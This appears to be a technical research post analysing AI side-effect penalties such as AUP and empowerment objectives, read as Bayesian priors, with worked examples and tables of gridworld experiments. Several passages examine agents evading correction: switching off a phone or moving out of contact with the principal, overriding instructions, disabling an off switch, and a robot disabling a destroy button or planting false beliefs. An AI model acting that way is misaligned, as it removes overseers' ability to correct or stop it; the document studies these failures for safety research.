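In a simple example, an agent doesn't know whether Alice wants job A or job B, and each is equally likely. Every step spent on the right job is worth 1. Until Alice tells the agent which job she wants, it does A and earns 0.5 per step on average. Afterwards it earns 1 per step, which is worth 10 in total at γ = 0.9. At each step, there is a 0.1 chance that Alice phones to tell it. At the start, the agent can leave the phone on or turn it off. If the phone is off, she has to come in person, which lowers the chance to 0.01 per step.

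The derivation uses the same p whatever the agent does. Both actions lead to the same mean reward and the same attainable utility, so both are worth

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.1\times 0.9\times 10}{1 - 0.9\times 0.9} = 7.37$$

With the correct chance of 0.01, turning the phone off is worth only 5.41. The agent loses 1.96 of expected true reward, but R′ does not penalize the loss. If the ringing were even slightly inconvenient, an agent that maximizes R′ would turn the phone off.

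The formula can also reward the agent for moving where Alice can't contact it. Suppose a distant workshop, out of contact with Alice, has better tools, so that the right job would be worth 1.2 per step there if the agent knew which job that was. The derivation gives moving there a value of 8.32, compared with 7.37 for staying, because the average optimal value is higher at the workshop. But the agent would never learn which job Alice wanted, so it would collect only 5.

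Right after Theorem 2.7, Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximizes its own POWER poses both dangers. If an agent's model let its actions affect the chance of a reveal, the agent would give up as much as 1.96 to keep the phone on. But as in the Off-Switch Game, the incentive depends on how unsure the agent is. If it were 99% sure that Alice wanted A, the phone would be worth only 0.04 to it, and it would turn the phone off to avoid a small inconvenience.

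### Partial, mistaken and missing corrections

In the game, the principal's message is always true, so the agent has no reason to doubt it. If messages can be wrong, a Bayesian agent might overrule them. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that Alice wants A, but she tells it to do B, and she gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time, whichever she wants. The probability that she wants A is still 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045), or 0.68, so the agent carries on with A. A more realistic model of the message therefore makes the agent less obedient. A designer who wants obedience in such cases can't rely on the agent's uncertainty and needs something else, such as a separate rule for deferring to people.

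The message also has to be complete. In the world with a vase and ten other features, Alice would have to state a reward for each of the 2,048 states. The agent then follows the best policy for that reward and stops trying to keep options open. But she needed to correct the agent because her original reward left something out. If she has ten wants and remembers each with a probability of 0.9, she names all ten only 35% of the time. Otherwise, the agent treats an incomplete list as complete and may destroy what she left out.

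Inverse reward design suggests a better approach, which is to treat the correction as one more observation. If Alice returns and tells the agent not to break vases, it should update its beliefs about vases and remain uncertain about lamps. There is then no single moment when its caution can end. This approach is closer to the iterated game that motivated AUP.

An agent can also learn from silence. Suppose Alice is watching the agent walk up to the vase and would call out with probability 0.8 if she wanted it whole. When she stays quiet, the probability that she wants it whole falls from 0.1 to about 0.02. In the delayed specification game, the agent could learn nothing from her silence. An agent that learns from silence has to know whether anyone is watching. If Alice has left the building, her silence is not evidence, and an agent that assumes she is there will become too confident that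 she doesn't want the vase whole.

### Abilities the agent has and people lack

In the game, the agent's attainable utility is the right measure of how well the principal will do, because the principal only sends the message and the agent does all the work afterwards. Real principals also do things themselves, such as opening doors, using tools and arranging flowers, so the agent's attainable utility may not be the right measure for them.

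Turner's example of vases on the other side of the planet shows how far the two measures can differ. Suppose an agent breaks those vases, and a possible later task is to put flowers in one of them. The agent would need 2,000 steps to get there. With γ at 0.996, the task was worth 0.0003 to it before the damage, so the penalty for that task can't exceed 0.0003 before weighting. For an owner standing one step from the vase, the same task was worth 0.996, about 3,000 times as much.

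The discrepancy depends on what the auxiliary rewards measure. A reward for the vase being whole, wherever it is, would drop in full because the agent does not have to travel to collect the reward. A reward that requires the agent to carry out a task or observe something would hardly drop.

The problem can arise without distance. If the agent leaves a workplace with the only key in its pocket, it can still do every later task that needs the key, but everyone else is locked out.

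The repair is mathematically simple. The proof of the value formula uses V\*_R only as the true reward collected after the reveal, so another forecast of that reward can replace it, as long as the forecast depends only on the state and the true reward. The forecast could include the principal's own actions, and the result would still be an expected value under a prior. But the agent would then need a model of how people behave, whereas V\* only requires it to solve for its own best policy.

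### Averaging over other people's values

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, make this replacement in a setting with no reveal. The agent works alone until its task ends, and other people or agents then use the environment. When the task ends in state s′, the agent's reward for that step is

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

Here r₁ is the agent's own task reward, each V is a possible value function for somebody else, and P(V) is the weight on that V. The two α's are "caring coefficients", which set how much the agent's own reward and other people's values count. Without discounting, the future-task reward is a special case in which every V is the agent's own optimal value for some task.

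In one of their experiments, the problem of the key, two agents each have to make a box in a factory that has only one key. In the version where both work at the same time, the first agent's reward includes α₂ times the expected reward of the second agent, which follows a fixed policy.

| Weight α₂ on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | First agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
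| 0 to 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on the way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other go first |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so it returns the key once α₂ is above 1/90. An agent that lets the other go first loses 8 and the other gains 8, so the second threshold is 1. An agent that valued only its own later abilities would have no reason to return the key.

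Alamdari and colleagues let the distribution P(V) represent the possible wants of one person, the wants of several people, or a mixture of the two. A weight of one half could therefore mean that Alice has an even chance of wanting the vase, or that Alice certainly wants it and Bob certainly doesn't. The sum is the same in both cases, although a designer who cares about fairness might treat them differently. The coefficient α₂ represents a choice about how much other people should matter, not the odds of a correction or an error.

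They also consider two other ways to combine the values: taking the worst one, or taking an average that ignores improvements on the initial state. In one example, several agents will want to play with a doll after the first agent is done with it. With the plain average, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of them. With the worst case, it minimizes the doll's distance to whichever agent is furthest away. With the average that ignores improvements, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving the doll would make one agent worse off. Only the plain average is an expected value under P(V).

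In that form, the method fixes the problem of whose abilities count and keeps the Bayesian reading. But the agent needs realistic value functions for other people, and Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain them. They also note that people's rewards may be on different scales. Nobody corrects the agent in this model, so it has no reason to remain correctable.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, describe a version that needs less information. The agent gets a bonus if other people can still start the tasks they may want to do, and it doesn't have to estimate how well those tasks would go. In a shared student kitchen, for example, a robot cook should leave some milk if others may need it. If the distribution over tasks is uniform, the bonus is proportional to the number of tasks people could start.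 This is again a uniform prior, but over people's tasks.

### Human power as the objective

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and make human ability the robot's whole objective, with no separate task reward. Their measure starts from the discounted probability C that a person would reach a given goal, taking into account how the robot expects that person and others to behave. A person who makes mistakes therefore has less power than a perfect planner in the same position. The power of one person is

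$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where g runs over every goal the person might have, and ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2. Someone who can choose among k goals and reach any of them for certain has log₂ k bits of power.

The sum gives every goal the same weight, as a uniform prior would. If ζ were 1 and there were no logarithm, I would be the future-task average multiplied by the number of goals, with the person's abilities in place of the agent's. With ζ at 2, I is no longer based on an average of those abilities. Suppose there are four goals. In one state, a person can certainly reach two of them but cannot reach the other two. In another, they can reach whichever goal they choose with probability one half. A uniform prior gives both states a value of one half, but I is 1 bit in the first and 0 in the second. C² is the chance that two independent attempts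 would both succeed, so a prior could reproduce the square only by changing the goals themselves.

The formula that combines several people's power is even further from an average. Heitzig and Potham chose it to protect those with the least power, and a parameter ξ sets how strongly it does so. With ξ at 2, if one person drops from 1 bit of power to 0, no gain for up to three others who also start at 1 bit can make up for the loss. With an expected value, a large enough gain could. Heitzig and Potham defend these as ethical choices about inequality and reliability, and do not present the objective as a belief about what anybody wants.

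Measuring human abilities does not guarantee that people can correct the robot. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Under most settings it disables the destroy button, because losing the robot permanently would leave the person with less power. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press the buttons too often, or they depend too much on its help. The robot may also give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour if accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to reach. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) lists the same concerns and adds that the gap in power between people and AI systems might grow.

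A more welcome effect is that the robot sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys, since an order may be a mistake and an irreversible action ends the person's chance to change their mind. In one example, where people give the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1%, the robot asks for one confirmation. Heitzig and Potham compare this with a discounted form of empowerment that Myers and colleagues used in 2024, which measures how much information a person's actions carry about later states. A robot that maximized that measure would obey immediately. In a deterministic one-step world, this kind of measure also equals log₂ k for k outcomes, so it ranks option sets by size, as the uniform prior over goals does.

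Heitzig and Potham's robot forms no beliefs about people's actual goals, so it cannot learn from an intact vase that Alice cares about the vase. They suggest a middle course in which the robot starts out ignorant, updates its beliefs as it observes people, and replaces the equal weights with a changing prior over goals. Depending on how fast it learned and forgot, it would act more like an assistant or more like a robot that keeps people's options open. If ζ stayed above 1 and the robot still considered all four goals equally likely, learning would not change its preference for two certain goals over an even chance at each of four.

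## Testing a penalty against held-out true rewards

The delayed specification game also suggests a direct way to test a penalty. The tester plays the principal, hides the true reward while the agent works, and reveals it at a set step. The agent's score is all the true reward it earns, before and after the reveal. If AUP protects wants that nobody told the agent about, an AUP agent should usually outscore an agent with no penalty. (The calculations in this section come from no source, except where the text names one.)

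Turner and colleagues ran this test in 2022, in four steps:

1. They trained a plain agent on the stated reward alone and a second agent on the AUP reward. Neither agent saw the rewards used for scoring.
2. Each agent acted for ten steps.
3. At step 10, each agent learned the true reward R and followed an optimal policy for it from wherever it stood.
4. They scored both runs by their discounted total of R and subtracted the plain agent's score from the AUP agent's.

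### Results in two gridworlds

Both environments are gridworlds, small grids in which the agent can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. In Options, a crate blocks the way to a goal square, and pushing it down traps it permanently in a corner. In Damage, a person paces back and forth in the agent's path, and the agent can bump into them. The stated reward is 1 for each step the agent spends on the goal, regardless of what happens to the crate or the person. The AUP agent had 20 random auxiliary rewards of the usual kind.

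Turner and colleagues scored the agents on three kinds of hidden reward. The first was a set of 1,000 random rewards. The second was the intended reward, which gives 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect. The third was the inverse of the second, so it rewards the side effect and penalizes being at the goal.

| AUP agent's score minus plain agent's score | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
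| Random rewards: share of draws above zero | 78% | 49% |
| Random rewards: mean | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random rewards: median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Intended reward | 472 | 495 |
| Inverse of the intended reward | −2 | −20 |

The random test rewards come from the same distribution as the auxiliary rewards. Testing on them therefore shows whether protecting 20 rewards drawn from that distribution also protects others, but not whether any principal's wants resemble these rewards.

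For the Bayesian reading, the mean matters more than the share of wins because an expected loss is a mean. Every state has a mean reward of 0.5 under this distribution, so the rewards from the first ten steps cancel on average, leaving only the difference in average optimal value at step 10. That difference is about 0.065 of reward per step in Options and 0.005 in Damage. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a principal whose reward is drawn from this distribution minds a wedged crate about 13 times as much as an injured person. This is because the prior gives people no special importance, so bumping into someone matters only if it prevents the agent from reaching some states.

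Turner and colleagues were unsure why the results for Damage looked different. A possible reason is that the person's movement changes the state at every step, so the agent can't stay in the state a random reward values most until the person is gone. For many random rewards, the plain agent therefore loses nothing by bumping into the person, and the AUP agent is only a few steps behind because it can still bump into them after the reveal. For other rewards, the best states include the person and the AUP agent gains. That would give a median near zero and a higher mean. The mean may also be partly luck. If the 1,000 differences had a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the mean would be 0.63, and 1.22 would be barely distinguishable from zero.

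The gains on the intended reward are close to the largest possible. A gap of 472 is only possible if the −2 recurs at every step, and at γ = 0.996 a loss of 2 per step forever adds up to 500. But an agent could do well on this test just by standing still until the reveal, because the first ten steps carry only 3.9% of the discounted weight. Suppose the plain agent causes the damage at step 2 and reaches the goal at step 5, while an idle agent sets off at step 10 and takes a safe route of seven steps. The idle agent would beat the plain one by about 485, which lies between AUP's two results. Turner and colleagues did not include an idle agent, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much AUP improves on waiting.

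The inverse reward tests whether the agent can still serve a principal who wants the opposite. Turner and colleagues attribute the small losses to the first ten steps, when the AUP agent has not yet caused the side effect. In Damage, the agent misses 2 reward per step for about ten steps, which accounts for the full loss of 20. The plain agent would be the better choice only if the probability that the principal wanted the inverse reward were above 99.6% in Options or 96.1% in Damage.

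### The run without the absolute value

The agent that Turner and colleagues trained without AUP's absolute value learned the same prefix policies as the AUP agent, so it received the same scores. The formula they print for it has the opposite sign to an expected loss and so rewards the agent for losing attainable utility:

$$R_{\text{env}}(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(Q^*_i(s,a) - Q^*_i(s,\text{no-op})\Big)$$

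(The large brackets are not in the original.) The reported behaviour doesn't fit this formula. In Options, the two agents' average optimal values at step 10 differ by about 16. If most of that difference comes from the crate, the four candidate formulas treat pushing it into the corner as follows, at the experiment's λ of 0.01:

| Formula | Change in reward for wedging the crate |
|---|---|
| As printed | +0.16 |
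| Opposite sign, an expected loss | −0.16 |
| Absolute value of the average change | −0.16 |
| AUP, the average of the absolute changes | −0.16 or lower |

The scaled stated reward is only 0.004 per step on the goal, so a bonus of 0.16 equals the reward from about 40 steps there. An agent trained on the printed formula should have wedged the crate at once, especially since that is also the quickest way to the goal. The AUP agent avoided wedging the crate, and the agent without the absolute value reportedly avoided it too.

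The experiment may therefore have used a different sign from the one in print. Turner's thesis has the same formula, but that chapter reprints the paper, so it isn't an independent check. Both versions call the formula a "power penalty", which suggests that the minus sign was deliberate, since the agent would then lose reward for gaining power. But both also describe it as penalizing "changes in its average optimal value", which would fit the third row of the table. The published code could show which formula the agent was trained on, and until someone checks it, the run is not evidence for or against the reading. If it was the second or the third, the result would support the reading in these two gridworlds, because wedging the crate mostly causes losses and the formulas then nearly agree. If it was the first, the learned policy needs another explanation.

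### What the ablation can tell apart

The earlier tests scored agents on side effects that the researchers had chosen in advance. In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, including Options and Damage. A hidden score gave 1 for finishing the task and −2 for causing the side effect. In Correction, the agent should let itself be switched off instead of disabling its off switch. In Offset, the conveyor-belt case, it should not put a rescued vase back on the belt. In Interference, it should not stop a pallet that is on its way to a person.

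They then changed one design choice at a time, which is known as an ablation.

| Version | Environments failed |
|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | None |
| AUP that penalizes only decreases | Correction |
| AUP compared with a separate do-nothing run | Offset |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Correction, Interference |
| Relative reachability | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

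Penalizing only decreases in attainable utility was enough in every environment except Correction, where it does not discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. The absolute value, the part of AUP that no prior can reproduce, therefore made a difference only where the agent could gain by resisting the principal. In the other four environments, AUP's behaviour is compatible with a penalty that corresponds to a prior, at least in a deterministic world.

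The ablation left out the version that matters most for reading the penalty as a prior, in which gains offset losses. An agent with that penalty should also fail Correction, and it might fail Interference, because stopping the pallet could keep options open. Testing it would take little work, since all five environments already exist.

The same table also suggests that the results of these tests depend very little on the prior. Relative reachability protects the ability to reach each single state, while the decreases-only version of AUP used 30 random rewards. Despite these quite different priors, their results differ only in Offset, and the do-nothing baseline explains that difference, because AUP also fails Offset with that baseline. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and absolute value.

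Five auxiliary rewards were enough to avoid the side effect in Options. This is consistent with the vase world result, where a few random rewards were enough to detect a loss but not its size.

### The future-task reward against another prior

Krakovna and colleagues counted side effects in four environments and interference in a fifth, Sushi. There, a dish moves along a belt towards a person who will eat it, and the agent should not take it off the belt. Vase resembles the room, and Box resembles Options. In the two Soko-coin environments, the agent collects two or three coins and can save time by pushing boxes into positions from which it can't retrieve them.

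The table covers the exact future-task agents and the learned ones, which used a neural network. Each number is a per-episode average over the last 1,000 episodes, and lower is better.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Returning to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
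| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, learned, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, learned, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the last environment, but the learned version caused about a third as many side effects there as an agent with no auxiliary reward. In Vase, it caused about an eighth as many.

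Unlike the AUP ablation, this table does compare different priors. The reward for returning to the start corresponds to a prior that puts all its probability on that one task. In Box, the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box whichever way it pushes, so it can't restore the starting state. With that prior, it therefore wedges the box in the corner. With a uniform prior, it pushes the box to the right, because some later tasks involve moving the box.

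The baseline filter changed the results only in Sushi, where a dish disappears if the agent does nothing. The exact agent took the dish in every episode without the filter and in none with it. This confirms that the filter works as designed, but not that the restricted prior describes what a principal wants, because Krakovna and colleagues decided in advance that leaving the dish alone was correct.

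Learning the values also affected what the agent could protect. The network was trained on goals from a stored set of 100 states the agent had encountered. A goal involving a state the agent never visited may therefore have little influence, even if the formula assigns every state the same probability.

### SafeLife and the single auxiliary reward

SafeLife is a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife in 2020. The agent earned reward for creating gray cells or removing red ones, while the hidden score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically added 4 to this score. The plain agent used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the AUP agent used PPO with the penalty.

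| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with the plain agent's | AUP's task reward, compared with the plain agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, few green cells | 27.8% | Slightly higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create gray cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These results vary considerably with the levels used. In a separate set of runs on the first task with the same settings, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as the plain agent, instead of 27.8% as many. The tests also used the same levels the agents had trained on.

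AUP used only one auxiliary reward here, a single number that a network learned to compress each picture of the game into. Read as a prior, this reward would make the agent certain that the principal wants an arbitrary number to be large. A Bayesian agent with that belief would try to increase its ability to raise the number, and it would protect green cells only if doing so helped. The AUP agent avoids changing that ability in either direction, so the reward is better described as a way to detect changes in the environment than as a belief about the principal.

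The choice of number still mattered. A variant that replaced the learned compression with a random projection of the picture cut side effects by 48% on the last task, but it had little effect on the other tasks and matched the plain agent on the task of removing red cells.

Adding auxiliary rewards made the results worse, and Turner and colleagues were surprised by how poorly AUP did with four or eight. If the auxiliary rewards were a sample from a prior, more of them should give a better estimate of the expected loss. One obstacle is that the agent learns each attainable utility with some error. Suppose an action changes nothing, but each estimated change has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. As the number of auxiliary rewards grows, the average signed change approaches 0, while the average absolute change approaches 0.80. Because AUP uses the absolute change, these errors add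 a penalty to harmless actions that more sampling can't remove. This explains why AUP may not benefit from more samples as an average over a prior would, though it doesn't explain why performance fell.

Turner and colleagues also suspected that the penalty helped the agent learn its task, because the AUP agent learned faster than the plain agent after the penalty began. Some of the AUP agent's advantage may therefore come from easier training. Comparing exact policies would rule out that explanation.

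### Comparing a penalty with the exact Bayesian policy

None of these tests included an agent that maximizes R′, the reward that solves the delayed specification game. Beating a plain agent shows that a penalty is better than ignoring side effects. Whether it acts as a prior depends on how close it comes to the agent that actually uses the prior. The gridworlds are small enough for an exact comparison:

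1. Take the five environments from the ablation and generate 1,000 candidate true rewards, each equal to the stated reward plus random noise with a mean of zero. The goal then matters to the principal, which it did not under the random rewards of 2022.
2. Treat these 1,000 rewards as the whole prior. Compute the attainable utility of each one in every state, average them, form R′ for a chosen chance p of a reveal at each step, and find the optimal policy. For a reveal fixed at step 10, work backwards from that step instead.
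3. Give AUP the same rewards as its auxiliary rewards. Include the decreases-only version, the signed version, a plain agent and an agent that does nothing. Run each penalty once with the weight that p implies and once with the weight that scores best.
4. Draw reveal times from the same distribution that the Bayesian agent assumes, and score every agent on the same rewards from the prior.
5. Keep the policies fixed and score them again on true rewards from other distributions, such as random feature weights or a reward that puts a high value on the person in Damage.

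No agent can beat the Bayesian one on average under the assumed prior, so if a penalized agent seems to do so by more than chance would explain, that suggests a mistake in the code. If the differences between two agents' scores have a standard deviation of 20, it takes about 1,600 independent draws for a mean difference of 1 to be two standard errors from zero.

The corresponding benchmark for the future-task reward is an agent that maximizes the expected number of completed tasks. The basic version at β = 1 already does this, so the comparison would measure the effect of the baseline filter and of choosing β by trial.

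The room with the vase is small enough to run this test by hand. The principal wants the agent to cross the room and is equally likely to like or dislike flowers, with the same numbers as before. The two candidate true rewards serve as AUP's auxiliary rewards, and λ is p/((1 − p)(1 − γ)), the value the signed version implies.

| Chance p of a reveal | λ | Bayesian agent | Signed version | AUP | True reward AUP loses |
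|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.75 | Detour | Detour | Shortcut | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 1.11 | Detour | Detour | Detour | 0 |
| 0.30 | 4.29 | Detour | Detour | Stands still | 0.121 |
| 0.50 | 10.0 | Detour | Detour | Stands still | 0.056 |

The total penalty is 0.417 for the shortcut and 0.266 for the detour, mostly for getting closer to the far side. AUP therefore takes the detour only when λ is between 1.02 and 2.47. A designer who tuned λ by trial and error would find this range and see AUP match the Bayesian agent at any p between 0.058 and about 0.95. The designer would not see from this match that λ no longer follows from p, so the comparison needs both settings.

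AUP does no better than the Bayesian agent in this room when the prior is wrong. Suppose the agents assume that flowers are worth 0.05 per step in either direction when they are really worth 0.1. At p = 0.1, both agents take the shortcut and lose 0.059. If they assume 0.1 but the principal doesn't care about flowers, both take the detour and lose 0.154. AUP makes the same mistakes because it estimates the damage from the same rewards.

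Larger environments could give other results, and each combination would have a different meaning:

| Under the assumed prior | Under wrong priors | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AUP ties at the implied weight | Ties | AUP acts as a Bayesian agent in these environments, although its formula differs |
| AUP ties only at a tuned weight | Ties | The prior may be right, but λ doesn't express the odds of a correction |
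| AUP loses | Wins | AUP is a robust rule that gives up some expected reward for protection against a bad prior |
| AUP loses | Loses | A designer who can write down the prior should use R′ directly |

If the signed version ties in an environment where AUP loses, AUP's loss comes from taking the absolute value. If the idle agent also ties, the environment is too easy to show a difference between the methods.

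This comparison is unfair to AUP in one respect, because the correction always arrives. An increase in attainable utility therefore never hurts the principal, and AUP can only lose by refusing one. A second version of the test should let some actions block the reveal, as disabling the off switch does in Correction. Suppose a tool would raise the value of the right job from 10 to 12, but taking it may cut the agent off from the principal. The agent would then have to guess between two equally likely jobs, for an expected value of 6. Taking the tool is a mistake if the chance of being cut off is above one third. The agent that maximizes R′ takes it anyway because its model omits that risk, while an AUP agent with a high enough λ leaves it. A third agent, whose model includes the risk, would leave the tool when the chance was above one third and take it when the chance was lower. Scoring all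 three at several levels of risk would show how much of AUP's protection a better model of the correction could replace.
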